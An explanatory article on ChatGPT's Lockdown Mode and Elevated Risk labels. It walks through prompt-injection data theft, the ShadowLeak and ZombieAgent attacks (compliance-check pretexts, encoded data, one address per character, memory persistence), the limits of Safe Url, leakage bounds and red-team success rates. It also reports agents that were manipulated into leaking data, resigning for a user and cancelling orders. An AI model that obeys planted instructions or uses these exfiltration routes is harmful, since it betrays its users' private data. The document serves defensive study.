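# Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT

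## What OpenAI released and the attack it addresses

Lockdown Mode is an optional security setting in ChatGPT, OpenAI's AI assistant. It turns off some or all of the features that can contact servers outside OpenAI, such as live web browsing. Elevated Risk labels, a milder measure, are standard warnings that OpenAI attaches to features whose security risks it does not yet consider fully addressed. OpenAI announced both in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* on 13 February 2026.

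Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels both address prompt injection, an attack in which instructions placed in content an AI system reads, such as a web page, email or file, lead it to act against its user's wishes. OpenAI intends Lockdown Mode mainly to prevent one result of this attack, data exfiltration, which is the transfer of private data to someone who should not have it. ChatGPT often has access to a lot of private data. A conversation may contain medical questions or a draft contract, and users can also connect ChatGPT to their email or file storage through what OpenAI calls apps (formerly connectors).

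The labels appear in ChatGPT, in OpenAI's Atlas browser and in its coding assistant Codex. For example, a developer giving Codex network access sees the label on the settings screen, next to an explanation of what will change and what could go wrong, and can still turn the access on. Lockdown Mode instead removes the feature, so that kind of choice doesn't come up during a conversation.

### Release dates and intended users

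OpenAI first offered Lockdown Mode on the ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Teachers plans. Administrators on those plans could assign it to members of their organisation. People with personal accounts could not turn it on, though OpenAI said it planned a consumer release "in the coming months".

That release came on 4 June 2026, when OpenAI extended the mode to personal accounts and to self-serve ChatGPT Business accounts, which a company sets up for itself. OpenAI's wording leaves it a little unclear how complete the extension was that day. A release note (OpenAI, 2026) is headlined "now available to all logged-in users", but OpenAI's update to its February announcement describes the mode as "rolling out". Its current help article, *Lockdown Mode*, says only that the mode "may be available to eligible personal accounts".

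Lockdown Mode launched in February, but several reports from that week in June treat June as the launch. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection against prompt injection* and The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* both present the mode as something OpenAI had just begun to release. In *OpenAI Help*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI "first teased this in February". The mistake is understandable, since most people could not find the switch until June. However, Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* already listed the four plans with access in mid-February, and Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls*, gives the right order of events. Any list of flaws found since the launch should therefore start from February, nearly four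 months earlier than the June reports suggest.

OpenAI does not think most people need the mode. In February it described the intended users as a small, highly security-conscious group, "such as executives or security teams at prominent organizations". By June it was also recommending the mode for moments when a user would accept fewer features in return for stricter limits. In a post that Willison quotes, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, referred to people whose risk is higher because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle. The broader June description seems more useful because it includes people who only occasionally need the mode, such as an accountant who spends one afternoon a year on a confidential merger.

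### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

Willison coined the term "prompt injection", naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a command to the site's database. Both attacks are possible because trusted instructions and untrusted content are combined in the same input. A language model receives its operator's rules, the user's request and any web page or email it has just fetched as one long sequence of tokens, the fragments of text it works on. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that a model cannot reliably judge how much weight to give an instruction based on its source. Developers can train or tell a model to ignore instructions in fetched content, which lowers the odds of a successful attack. Some risk remains because the same model can behave differently from one run to the next, and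 an attacker can phrase the same demand in endless ways.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, where a user tries to talk a model into breaking its maker's rules, for example by giving out a recipe for napalm. A prompt injection harms the user, whereas a jailbreak, if it has a victim, embarrasses the company that made the model. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) makes the same distinction, defining prompt injection as an attack in which a third party, neither the user nor the AI, slips instructions into the conversation. It compares the attack to phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into handing over passwords.

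In one of that explainer's examples of prompt injection, a user asks an AI system to research apartments, and text in a listing leads it to recommend that listing regardless of the user's criteria. In another, a user asks it to answer overnight emails, and one of them leads it to find the user's bank statements and share them with the sender. A defence against data exfiltration would not stop the apartment attack, because that attacker succeeds without learning anything about the user.

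The text of these attacks has changed as models have improved. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an early attacker could add a direct command for visiting AI agents to a Wikipedia article, and models would often comply. Newer models are less vulnerable to that, so attackers now use a con artist's methods, such as plausible pretexts, claims of authority and invented deadlines. These attacks are hard to filter because the software that screens incoming text has to recognise a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

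### From hostile text to stolen data

A theft by prompt injection takes four steps. Suppose that a user has asked ChatGPT to summarise the day's email.

1. Hostile text enters. The attacker puts instructions somewhere ChatGPT will read them, in this case by sending the user an email. White letters on a white background will do, since the model receives the text whatever the human reader can see.
2. The model follows the text. It handles the attacker's instructions as part of the job the user gave it.
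3. The model gathers private data. It looks through the mailbox or the conversation, using access that the user granted for perfectly good reasons.
4. An outbound request delivers the data. An outbound request is any message that a system sends to a server outside it, including a request to load a page or an image.

The last step is the least obvious, because loading a web page feels like receiving something. But a browser first has to send the address it wants, and an address has room for more than a destination. Here is an invented one:

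`soup-recipes.example/tomato?ref=maria-lopez-12-mill-lane`

The part before the first slash identifies the server, and the rest goes to that server as text. Websites commonly log every address that visitors request, so the server can record the text after the question mark even if it doesn't otherwise use it. If Maria Lopez's assistant loads this address, the owner of the site will find her name and street in the log, even if the page about tomato soup doesn't exist. ChatGPT doesn't have to show her anything either. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) lists loading an embedded image and previewing a link as cases where the request can happen in the background.

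So a rule against "sending" private data achieves little if the model can open any address. Loading a web page sends a request that includes the page's address, and an attacker who controls the address can make that request carry private data.

### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 Willison identified three conditions for this kind of theft and called the combination the "lethal trifecta". The assistant has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content (anything an attacker could have written), and it can communicate externally in a way that could carry data out.

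The theft fails if any one of these is missing. If the assistant reads nothing an attacker could have written, the hostile instructions never reach the model. If it has no access to private data, the model may follow the instructions and make the request, but the request will contain nothing worth stealing. If it has no way to send data out, the model may follow the instructions and find the bank statements, but it can't send them to the attacker.

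In principle, a defender can remove whichever condition the assistant can most easily do without. An assistant without private data cannot help with anyone's email, and one that avoids untrusted content cannot read the web or email. Inboxes feature often in these attacks because they hold private data and any stranger can add to them. Writing about Lockdown Mode a year later, Willison judged that the third condition, a way to send data out, was by far the easiest to restrict without making the assistant much less useful.

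According to OpenAI's help article, Lockdown Mode acts on "the final stage of data exfiltration" by turning off or limiting features that make outbound requests. Web browsing, for instance, uses cached content, which is copies of pages stored earlier that ChatGPT can read without contacting the original site. OpenAI's security engineers describe an attacker as needing a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong setting, such as following a link). Lockdown Mode removes sinks, but OpenAI acknowledges that hostile text can still arrive in a cached page or an uploaded file and spoil the answer. For example, the mode does not protect a user who is apartment hunting from a rigged listing.

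Lockdown Mode relies on deterministic controls, which are restrictions that ordinary software rules enforce whatever the AI model decides. The usual alternative is a second AI system that looks for attacks and blocks the ones it recognises. Willison is scornful of such products when they advertise a 95% catch rate, which is a failing grade in web security because an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through. A deterministic control doesn't depend on recognising attacks. If the software has no path by which a request can leave, rewording the hostile email won't create one.

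This argument holds only if every route for sending data out is closed, and there are many. Willison's examples include a call to another program's interface, an image that loads, and even a link the assistant offers for the user to click. He also lists fourteen cases between April 2023 and February 2025 in which researchers reported this type of data theft in products then in use, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app. The companies fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the specific route the data had taken. Two attacks on ChatGPT from 2025 show how such a fix can fall short.

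### ShadowLeak

Radware, a security company, demonstrated all four steps against Deep Research, the ChatGPT mode that reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. It called the attack ShadowLeak and made it public on 18 September 2025 (Radware, 2025).

In the demonstration, the user had connected Gmail to ChatGPT, allowed web search, and asked Deep Research to go through the day's emails for anything about the process for a new employee. The inbox contained a genuine HR email with an employee's full name and home address, and an email from the attacker that read like a routine note about a company restructuring. The body of the attacker's email contained instructions to the assistant, which an attacker could make invisible to a human reader. Deep Research read both emails, put the employee's name and home address into a URL on the attacker's server, and opened it. The user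 had not been careless, did not click on anything, and saw no sign of the attack.

*ShadowLeak*, Radware's account of its own research, reports that early attempts failed. Deep Research refused a plain instruction to send the data out, and refused again when the email said the user had requested the transfer. The version that succeeded disguised the request as an HR compliance check and told the agent to keep trying after failures. It also had the model encode the name and address first, so that the software layer beneath the model handled a harmless-looking string rather than recognisable personal details. The model's training and the checks beneath it both gave some protection, but the researchers eventually got past both.

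The published success rates differ. The researchers report 100% in repeated tests of their final version. A separate threat advisory, Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), reports that a simpler version worked about half the time, and considerably more often once the email conveyed urgency and the address looked like part of an HR system. OpenAI later reprinted much of the elaborate email and said it worked 50% of the time in testing. None of the three accounts gives the number of runs, so there is no good way to reconcile them. The discrepancy hardly changes the assessment, since an attacker who fails half the time can send a second email.

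In earlier attacks, the assistant displayed an image from the attacker's server, and the user's own device leaked the data by loading it, which a company's security tools had a chance of noticing. ShadowLeak instead sent the data from OpenAI's machines, where Deep Research runs. The data went straight to the attacker without crossing the victim's network, so blocking suspicious sites on that network would not have stopped the theft. Radware recommends that customers strip hidden text out of incoming email, but concedes that this is a weak defence here. Customers could not block the fourth step themselves, so OpenAI had to deal with it.

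Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, then acknowledged the flaw and marked it as resolved on 3 September, two weeks before the public disclosure. The attack was a demonstration, and Radware names no victims. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had not yet seen significant adoption of prompt injection by attackers.

### ZombieAgent and the limits of the fix

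OpenAI tried to stop attacks that wrote data into a URL by having ChatGPT open URLs only exactly as it had received them. ChatGPT would refuse to add anything to a URL, even when explicitly instructed to. Radware reported a way around this fix on 26 September 2025, eight days after ShadowLeak became public.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a method in which the attacker supplies 37 complete addresses in advance, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. The hostile instructions then have ChatGPT open them in the order that spells out the private data. ChatGPT breaks no rule because it doesn't alter any address. No single address contains anything about the user, because the attacker wrote them all before the conversation began. The attacker recovers the data from the server's log, which records the order in which ChatGPT opened the addresses.

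The researchers also made the theft persist across chats. ChatGPT has a memory feature that stores details about the user from one chat to the next. OpenAI had already recognized the danger of combining memory with outside data, so a chat that had used a connector could no longer use memory. Radware found that a chat could still use memory first and a connector afterward. A file that the user shared with ChatGPT once could plant instructions in memory that made ChatGPT read an email from the attacker before every reply and do whatever the email said. Another variant collected contacts from the inbox so that the attacker's server could email them the same malicious message. The researchers also altered a medical history stored in memory so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice, a kind of damage that requires no outbound request.

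Bugcrowd, which receives such reports for OpenAI, had reproduced the attack by 30 September. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, almost twelve weeks after the first report, and Radware (2026) published it on 8 January 2026. In the press release, Pascal Geenens, Radware's head of threat intelligence, called the lack of visibility into what AI agents do a blind spot "that attackers are already exploiting". His claim deserves some caution because the release gives no example and Radware was recruiting testers for a product that protects AI agents. The evidence for the flaws themselves is stronger, since Bugcrowd reproduced ZombieAgent and OpenAI published its own success rate for the ShadowLeak email.

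ZombieAgent showed that OpenAI's August fix blocked only one way of encoding data in a request. ChatGPT could still make requests to a server of the attacker's choosing, so the attacker only needed a different encoding. A control that stops the requests from leaving avoids this weakness, but it also takes away live browsing and much else, so most users will reasonably decline it. For them the requests continue, and OpenAI has to separate the harmful ones from the harmless, partly through Safe Url, its default check for web requests that might carry conversation data to a third party.

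## The protections ChatGPT has by default and what they leave open

Safe Url is one of several protections that every ChatGPT user has, with or without Lockdown Mode. OpenAI built them on the assumption that hostile text will sometimes fool the model. OpenAI compares ChatGPT to a customer service worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie to get them, and the worker may not catch every lie, so a sensible company also uses software to limit how much anyone can refund. ChatGPT's training corresponds to the worker's judgement, and Safe Url is closest to the refund limit.

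### Training and monitoring

According to OpenAI, attackers typically try to persuade ChatGPT to send a secret from the conversation to a third party, and in most cases the company knows of, the model's training leads it to refuse.

OpenAI teaches this refusal by attacking its own models. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a language model that the company trained to write injections against the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacking model can try a draft in a simulator, read a full record of how the agent would have reasoned and acted, and revise the draft before using it. In one attack it found, an email planted in a user's inbox contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's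 behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the automated attacker and released that version to all Atlas users.

The current version of this attacker is GPT-Red. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company trained it alongside a collection of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection worked, and a defender earned one when it resisted and still completed its original task. The task requirement matters because a model that refused everything would be very secure but useless. OpenAI has used GPT-Red or a precursor in training each production model since GPT-5.3.

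OpenAI also monitors ChatGPT for attacks by outsiders and can use the techniques it finds to train its models. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added automated monitoring wherever the model uses tools. That monitoring looks for misaligned behaviour in general, not specifically for prompt injection.

A monitor has to check an agent's outbound requests as well as its replies. *Silent Egress* (2026) reports tests on a locally run agent, unrelated to ChatGPT, that automatically previewed web addresses. Hostile text caused an unintended outbound request about 89% of the time, while the agent still gave the user a normal-looking reply. Safety checks that read only the reply missed 95% of the successful attacks.

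### Confirmation requests and sandboxes

ChatGPT's agents ask the user to confirm certain consequential actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the confirmation policy as a set of instructions that the model is trained to follow, rather than as a rule enforced by ordinary software. An email that gets the model to send something could therefore also get it to skip the confirmation.

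OpenAI tested the confirmation policy in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software. Ambiguous instructions, complicated permissions and similar files or records made the tasks hard, but the tests didn't include injection attacks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, the policy cut the rate of misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, from 18.8% to 8.0%. With GPT-6 Astra, the rate was 3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it. The policy reduced Astra's unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but it had no visible effect on data exfiltration, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

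ChatGPT can create and run small applications, for example in its Canvas workspace. OpenAI runs these in a sandbox, an isolated environment where code has limited access to data and the network. The sandbox can detect unexpected communications and prompt the user for consent, so these consent requests don't depend on the model's judgement.

All of these requests depend on the user reading them. OpenAI advises people to check that the information an agent is about to share suits the context, and to avoid broad prompts such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". A broad prompt makes it easier for a hostile instruction to be mistaken for part of the task.

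### How Safe Url checks an address

Safe Url is for cases where training has failed and the model is about to send private data to a stranger. OpenAI applies it to pages and images that ChatGPT loads, to navigation and bookmarks in Atlas, and to searches and navigation in Deep Research. As OpenAI describes it, the check works like this:

1. The agent proposes an address, perhaps for an article it wants to read or an image it wants to display.
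2. The system looks for that exact address in an index of public web addresses. OpenAI's crawler builds the index much as a search engine would, and it has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
3. If the address is in the index, ChatGPT loads it without asking.
4. If the address isn't there, the system treats it as unverified. It either blocks the request and has the agent try another site, or shows the user a warning. The warning displays the full address, explains that opening it may share conversation data with a third-party site, and lets the user open or copy the link.

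The invented soup address from earlier ended in Maria Lopez's name and street. The crawler may well have recorded `soup-recipes.example/tomato`. It would have no record of the version ending in `maria-lopez-12-mill-lane` unless somebody had published that link, so ChatGPT wouldn't load it automatically. This check doesn't require identifying a street address as private or having any information about the soup site's owner.

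OpenAI rejected using a list of trusted sites, partly because many legitimate sites offer redirects, which are links that immediately forward the visitor to another site. A request could pass a check on the first site and still end up on an attacker's server. A strict list would also produce constant warnings, because people visit far more than the few most popular sites, and OpenAI expected users to learn to click through the warnings without thinking. Safe Url should produce fewer warnings, though a harmless page that the crawler hasn't reached yet will still count as unverified.

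OpenAI took nearly three years to reach this design. The security researcher Johann Rehberger describes the history in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. In early 2023 he reported to OpenAI that an attacker could extract data from ChatGPT without the user clicking on anything, and found little interest in fixing it. Microsoft fixed the same flaw in Bing Chat that May. OpenAI added a first version of the check in December 2023 but didn't explain how it decided which addresses were safe. Rehberger found ways around the check and discovered that the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS didn't have it at all. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025.

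A later attack, ZombieAgent, spelled out private data by having ChatGPT open addresses that the attacker had prepared. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that OpenAI responded by restricting which links from emails ChatGPT could open, with an exception for links in a well-known public index. OpenAI described the general method in a January 2026 paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*.

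OpenAI promises only that Safe Url should prevent an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address when it fetches something. Safe Url doesn't make a page's content trustworthy or stop hostile instructions on an indexed page from reaching the model.

### How much a public page can reveal

An address can pass Safe Url and still leak information, because a site's owner can see which pages a visitor opens. Suppose an attacker owns two ordinary, indexed pages, one about tomato soup and one about leek soup. A hostile document contains instructions for ChatGPT to open the tomato page if the merger in the user's files is going ahead, and the leek page if it isn't. Neither address contains private data, and both were public before the conversation began. But if ChatGPT follows the instructions, the attacker can tell from the server's log whether the merger is going ahead.

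The amount of information that leaks this way has a simple upper limit. A choice between two equally likely pages reveals one bit, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the attacker can see which of N equally likely pages ChatGPT fetched, each fetch reveals up to

log₂(N) bits.

A fetch from eight equally likely pages reveals three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one page in eight. If some pages are more likely than others, the average fetch reveals less. Over k fetches from N pages, the attacker can distinguish at most Nᵏ possibilities.

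With ZombieAgent's 37 addresses, each fetch could reveal about 5.2 bits. The table gives the minimum number of fetches needed to reveal a six-digit login code and the 24 characters of Maria's name and street, assuming that all codes are equally likely and all strings of characters are equally likely.

| Pages the attacker controls | Bits per fetch | Fetches for a six-digit code | Fetches for 24 characters |
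|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 126 |
| 37 | 5.2 | 4 | 24 |
| 1,369 (one for each pair of characters) | 10.4 | 2 | 12 |
| 50,653 (one for each group of three) | 15.6 | 2 | 8 |

Adding pages helps the attacker less and less. Going from 37 pages to 1,369 only halves the number of fetches needed to leak Maria's details, and even with 1,369 pages, a 3,000-character contract would take 1,500 fetches. Safe Url therefore protects long documents much better than short secrets, and it hardly protects a yes-or-no answer at all.

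Rehberger reaches a similar conclusion on his blog, Embrace The Red. He calls the check a significant improvement that has made attacks more complex, but he doesn't consider the problem solved. He described the trick of using one address per letter in 2023, and he notes that OpenAI acknowledges it in its paper. The attacker's pages now have to be in OpenAI's index, which isn't much of an obstacle because anyone with a fairly large website or blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough for the letters and digits. A more ambitious attacker could teach the model a vocabulary of thousands.

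Rehberger suggests two further restrictions. OpenAI could store each response for a few minutes, so that a repeat visit wouldn't produce a new request, or it could stop an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. Either would disrupt a scheme with one page per letter, since Maria's details contain several a's and l's. However, an attacker could use a separate group of pages for each position in the text. For 24 characters, this would take 24 × 37, or 888, pages, which is within the range Rehberger has in mind. Separate groups would also let the attacker put the letters in order when requests arrive out of sequence. Rehberger acknowledges that some leakage would remain.

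The calculation gives an upper limit. Real attacks will often leak less, because the model has to follow the attacker's code faithfully over many steps and any step can fail. In *Silent Egress*, splitting a secret across several requests reduced the measured leakage by 73%, although it also helped the attacker evade defences that inspect each request separately.

Rehberger's last concern is that some developers at OpenAI may not know the check exists and may build a feature without it. The missing checks in the macOS and iOS apps suggest that he is right to worry. Rules about exact addresses can also be bypassed. Anthropic lets its Claude assistant fetch only addresses that the user typed or that its search tool returned, but Ayush Paul found a way around that rule, as Willison reported in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (2026).

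### How often injections still succeed

Safe Url matters less if the model rarely follows hostile instructions. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, include two kinds of measurement. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-Red hides instructions in third-party content, and the company reports the share of attacks the model resists. The other measurement comes from Gray Swan, an outside company that specialises in attacking AI systems. It used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that were writing code, using tools or operating a computer. The attacks' goals included data theft and unauthorised payments. Gray Swan then estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario.

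| Model | Test | Success rate for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-Red, per attempt | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-Red, per attempt | 4.20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, at least once in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, at least once in 15 attempts | 8.5% |

Most people weren't using Astra, which had the most impressive result here, at 0.21%. When ChatGPT moved to GPT-6 on 7 October 2026, paid plans got GPT-6 Sol, and the free and Go plans got GPT-6 Luna. Their figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), as reported by 鲍 in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. By this measure, an injection was about 14 times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Astra, and 20 times as likely against Luna.

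Luna may even have become slightly worse. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives 2.94% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, though OpenAI revises its tests over time and a gap this small may mean little. All these figures predate OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November.

As TechRepublic points out, these percentages are the share of attempts that succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, so they don't give the chance that a particular ChatGPT user will lose data. GPT-Red is also a far better attacker than most criminals, at least for now, but a criminal can try more than once.

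If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For GPT-6 Sol, 2.87% per attempt would become about 35% after 15 attempts. That is probably too high, because some situations are much harder to attack than others, and an attacker who keeps trying a hard one keeps failing. VentureBeat reports an example from an Anthropic model. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the formula, at least one success in 200 attempts would be nearly certain, but the measured rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Repeated attempts still clearly improve an attacker's chances.

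Tests with a fixed set of attacks also can't measure how well a model resists an attacker who learns from failure. In a copy of an earlier injection contest, OpenAI had human attackers and GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1, an older model. The humans succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%, so the human results alone would have made the model seem far safer than it was.

GPT-Red also attacked Vendy, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulated copy and then used its best attack on the real agent. The attack made Vendy cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

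A high GPT-6 score against GPT-Red partly reflects training, because OpenAI trained the newer models to resist GPT-Red's attacks. Gray Swan's 8.5% is more informative in that respect because its attacks came from outside OpenAI. But Gray Swan took them from contests held in the first half of 2026, before Astra's release. Neither number measures how well a capable attacker would do after a few weeks of adapting to Astra.

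Less evidence is available about ChatGPT as a complete product, with all its layers in place. *The Framing Gap* (2026) describes an independent test of whether web pages and other outside content could make an agent disclose a secret it had explicit orders to protect. The effective attacks presented the disclosure as part of the task, much as ShadowLeak presented it as a compliance check. A model accessed through a developer interface, without ChatGPT's surrounding software, leaked the secret in up to 100% of trials, but ChatGPT itself leaked it in none of 48 valid trials.

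That is encouraging, but 48 trials are too few to show that the success rate is close to zero. If the true rate were 6%, all 48 would still fail about one time in twenty. The researchers also couldn't see inside ChatGPT, so they don't attribute the result to any particular layer.

### Whether Lockdown Mode implies weak defaults

Willison liked Lockdown Mode when it reached personal accounts in June 2026, but he inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's defaults lack "robust protection" against a "sufficiently determined" attacker.

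This inference is a little hasty. An optional stricter setting implies that some risk remains and that some customers will give up features to reduce it, but the remaining risk could be tiny.

The conclusion holds up, because there is better evidence for it than the existence of the mode. Safe Url lets a few bits of information through with each public page, and the models that most ChatGPT users had in October still followed roughly one in 35 or one in 24 of GPT-Red's hidden instructions. OpenAI conceded much of this in December 2025, before it announced Lockdown Mode, when it wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees difficult.

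Willison's claim about "sufficiently determined" attackers is hard to refute, since almost any defence fails against enough determination. It is more useful to ask how much effort an attack takes. A clumsy injection will almost certainly fail. A skilled attacker may need dozens of attempts to fool the model, but sending emails costs next to nothing. The attacker must then get the data past Safe Url, which is feasible for a login code but very laborious for a whole contract.

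OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, responded in a post that Willison added to his own. Stuckey neither accepted nor disputed Willison's inference, but wrote that Lockdown Mode isn't meant for everyone and that the loss of functionality is worthwhile for people with an elevated risk profile. OpenAI's February announcement presented the mode as an addition to business plans that, by the company's account, already had "enterprise-grade data security". Both statements are about who should turn the mode on, so Willison could still be right about the defaults.

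The advice is reasonable for targeted attacks. Someone might send a chief executive 200 carefully varied emails, but few people would go to that trouble for a stranger with nothing obvious to steal. It works less well for untargeted attacks. ZombieAgent could spread by itself through a victim's contacts, without anyone choosing them as targets, and hostile text on a public web page reaches any assistant that reads it. Most mailboxes contain login codes and password resets, whoever owns them. Stuckey's criteria include the type of data a person works with, which is probably a better guide than job title, since users can know what ChatGPT has access to but usually can't know whether anyone is targeting them.

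## What Lockdown Mode turns off and what it leaves on

Lockdown Mode turns off or limits six capabilities: live web browsing, images in responses, Deep Research, Agent Mode, network access for code written in Canvas, and file downloads. It also restricts apps, with different rules for personal accounts and managed workspaces, which are organisations' accounts that administrators control.

### Why OpenAI calls the mode deterministic

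OpenAI says Lockdown Mode disables capabilities "deterministically", meaning that ordinary software enforces the restrictions regardless of what the model has read. Willison (2026) considers it crucial that no AI system evaluates the restrictions, because a sufficiently devious attack could subvert that system too.

This also explains why the mode targets the last step of the theft and not the injection itself. A programmer can write an exact rule about outbound requests, since OpenAI's computers either send a request or don't, but nobody knows how to write one for hostile instructions. The same sentence, "Please forward this to our new accountant", could be an attack in one email and a normal request in the next.

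Lockdown Mode leaves browsing on but limits it to cached content, because that limit can be enforced with an exact rule. OpenAI disables a feature entirely when it can't give "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety" for it.

The rules don't cover every route by which data could leave. *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one such route, a flaw in ChatGPT's HTML preview. OpenAI also warns that data could still leave through apps, combinations of features it hasn't foreseen, or new techniques.

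### Live web browsing

With Lockdown Mode off, ChatGPT can fetch a page from the site's own server. Safe Url catches most addresses that contain private text, but ChatGPT's choice among N public pages can still reveal up to log₂(N) bits of information.

With the mode on, ChatGPT can read only cached content. OpenAI illustrates this with a diagram that has a private web cache inside a secure boundary, and the public web and an attacker outside it. A lookup then works roughly like this:

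1. ChatGPT requests the page from the cache, which is inside OpenAI's network.
2. If the cache has a copy, ChatGPT reads it.
3. If the cache has no copy, ChatGPT does without the page.

The site's server is not involved in any of these steps. It received a request when OpenAI made the copy, but that request was unrelated to this user's conversation, so the log entry contains no information about the conversation.

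In the earlier example of the merger and the two soup pages, ChatGPT may still follow the hostile instructions and read the tomato page. But it reads OpenAI's cached copy, so the attacker's log looks the same whichever page ChatGPT chose. Cached browsing therefore prevents this leak, which Safe Url does not.

This works only if the cache never fetches a missing page on demand. If it did, the attacker would still receive the request, but from a different computer. OpenAI says that "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network" when ChatGPT browses in this mode, which rules out such fetches.

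Whether a cached page is good enough depends on the question. An old copy of an encyclopedia article is usually fine, but an old share price or train timetable can be worse than nothing because the answer looks complete. OpenAI warns that search results may be limited, unavailable or stale, so a lawyer checking whether a regulation is still in force should use an ordinary browser. Pages behind a login are probably missing from the cache.

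### Images in responses

ChatGPT can normally illustrate an answer with pictures from the web, and a picture's address can carry private data just as a page's address can. The picture can be a single transparent pixel that the user doesn't notice. The Next Web calls this a pixel-based data channel, and it works without a click.

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT "may not" display images in regular responses or retrieve them from the web. A user who asks how to tell two mushrooms apart may get only a description, even though photographs would help. The words "may not" leave it slightly unclear whether OpenAI blocks every image, but Digital Trends' *ChatGPT now has a Lockdown Mode but should you enable it* reports that ChatGPT can no longer include images in its responses at all.

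Users can still upload their own images and generate new ones. Uploads go to OpenAI, and OpenAI's own model generates new images, so neither requires contacting a third-party server.

### Deep Research and Agent Mode

Deep Research opens many pages for a single report, mostly while the user is doing something else, so an attacker has many outbound requests to exploit. The 24 page visits that spell out Maria Lopez's name and street would look odd in a quick answer but could easily pass unnoticed in a long research task, and the ShadowLeak attack on Deep Research needed only one visit.

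Lockdown Mode disables Deep Research, including the version for shopping. Users can still ask ordinary questions about cached pages and combine the answers themselves, but that is a lot of work for a market survey with fifty sources.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes how Agent Mode let ChatGPT operate a virtual browser, where it could click buttons, fill in forms and use websites the user had signed in to, as well as read pages. In OpenAI's example of the danger, a user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner by checking a calendar and recent emails. During its research, the agent comes across a malicious comment with instructions to find a password reset code in Gmail and send it to a malicious website.

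An attacker who controls an agent like this doesn't need to hide text in a web address, because the agent can submit it through a form. It could even post the code as a public comment on a respectable site, where the attacker can read it. OpenAI gave the agent safeguards, including confirmation requests and a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise it on certain sites. Lockdown Mode instead removes the whole feature, so users can't delegate jobs such as booking a table.

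OpenAI has since retired Agent Mode and directs users to a newer product, ChatGPT Work. This complicates the question of what Lockdown Mode covers.

### Canvas code and file downloads

OpenAI's *Feature controls and integrations with your tools* describes Canvas as an interface within ChatGPT for writing and coding projects that need editing and revision. A user might ask for a currency converter and run it there. To get today's exchange rates, the converter's code tries to contact a service that publishes them, and the user can approve the connection.

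An attacker can extract more data through code with network access than through a web address, because an address holds a limited amount of text, whereas a program can send a whole document in one request. It is also hard for the user to decide whether to allow access, because a currency converter has a good reason to go online, even if it also sends out a contract.

With Lockdown Mode on, users can't approve network access for Canvas code, so the restriction doesn't depend on the user's judgement or the model's. A currency converter built in Canvas, for example, can still do its arithmetic, but someone has to type in the exchange rates.

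When a user asks for an analysis of a public dataset, ChatGPT can download the file and run code on it. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, reports January experiments in which the sandbox blocked ordinary code from making web requests, while a separate, more privileged tool downloaded files from certain public addresses. So even when the code has no internet access, a download can send an address to an outside server, which carries the same risk as opening a page.

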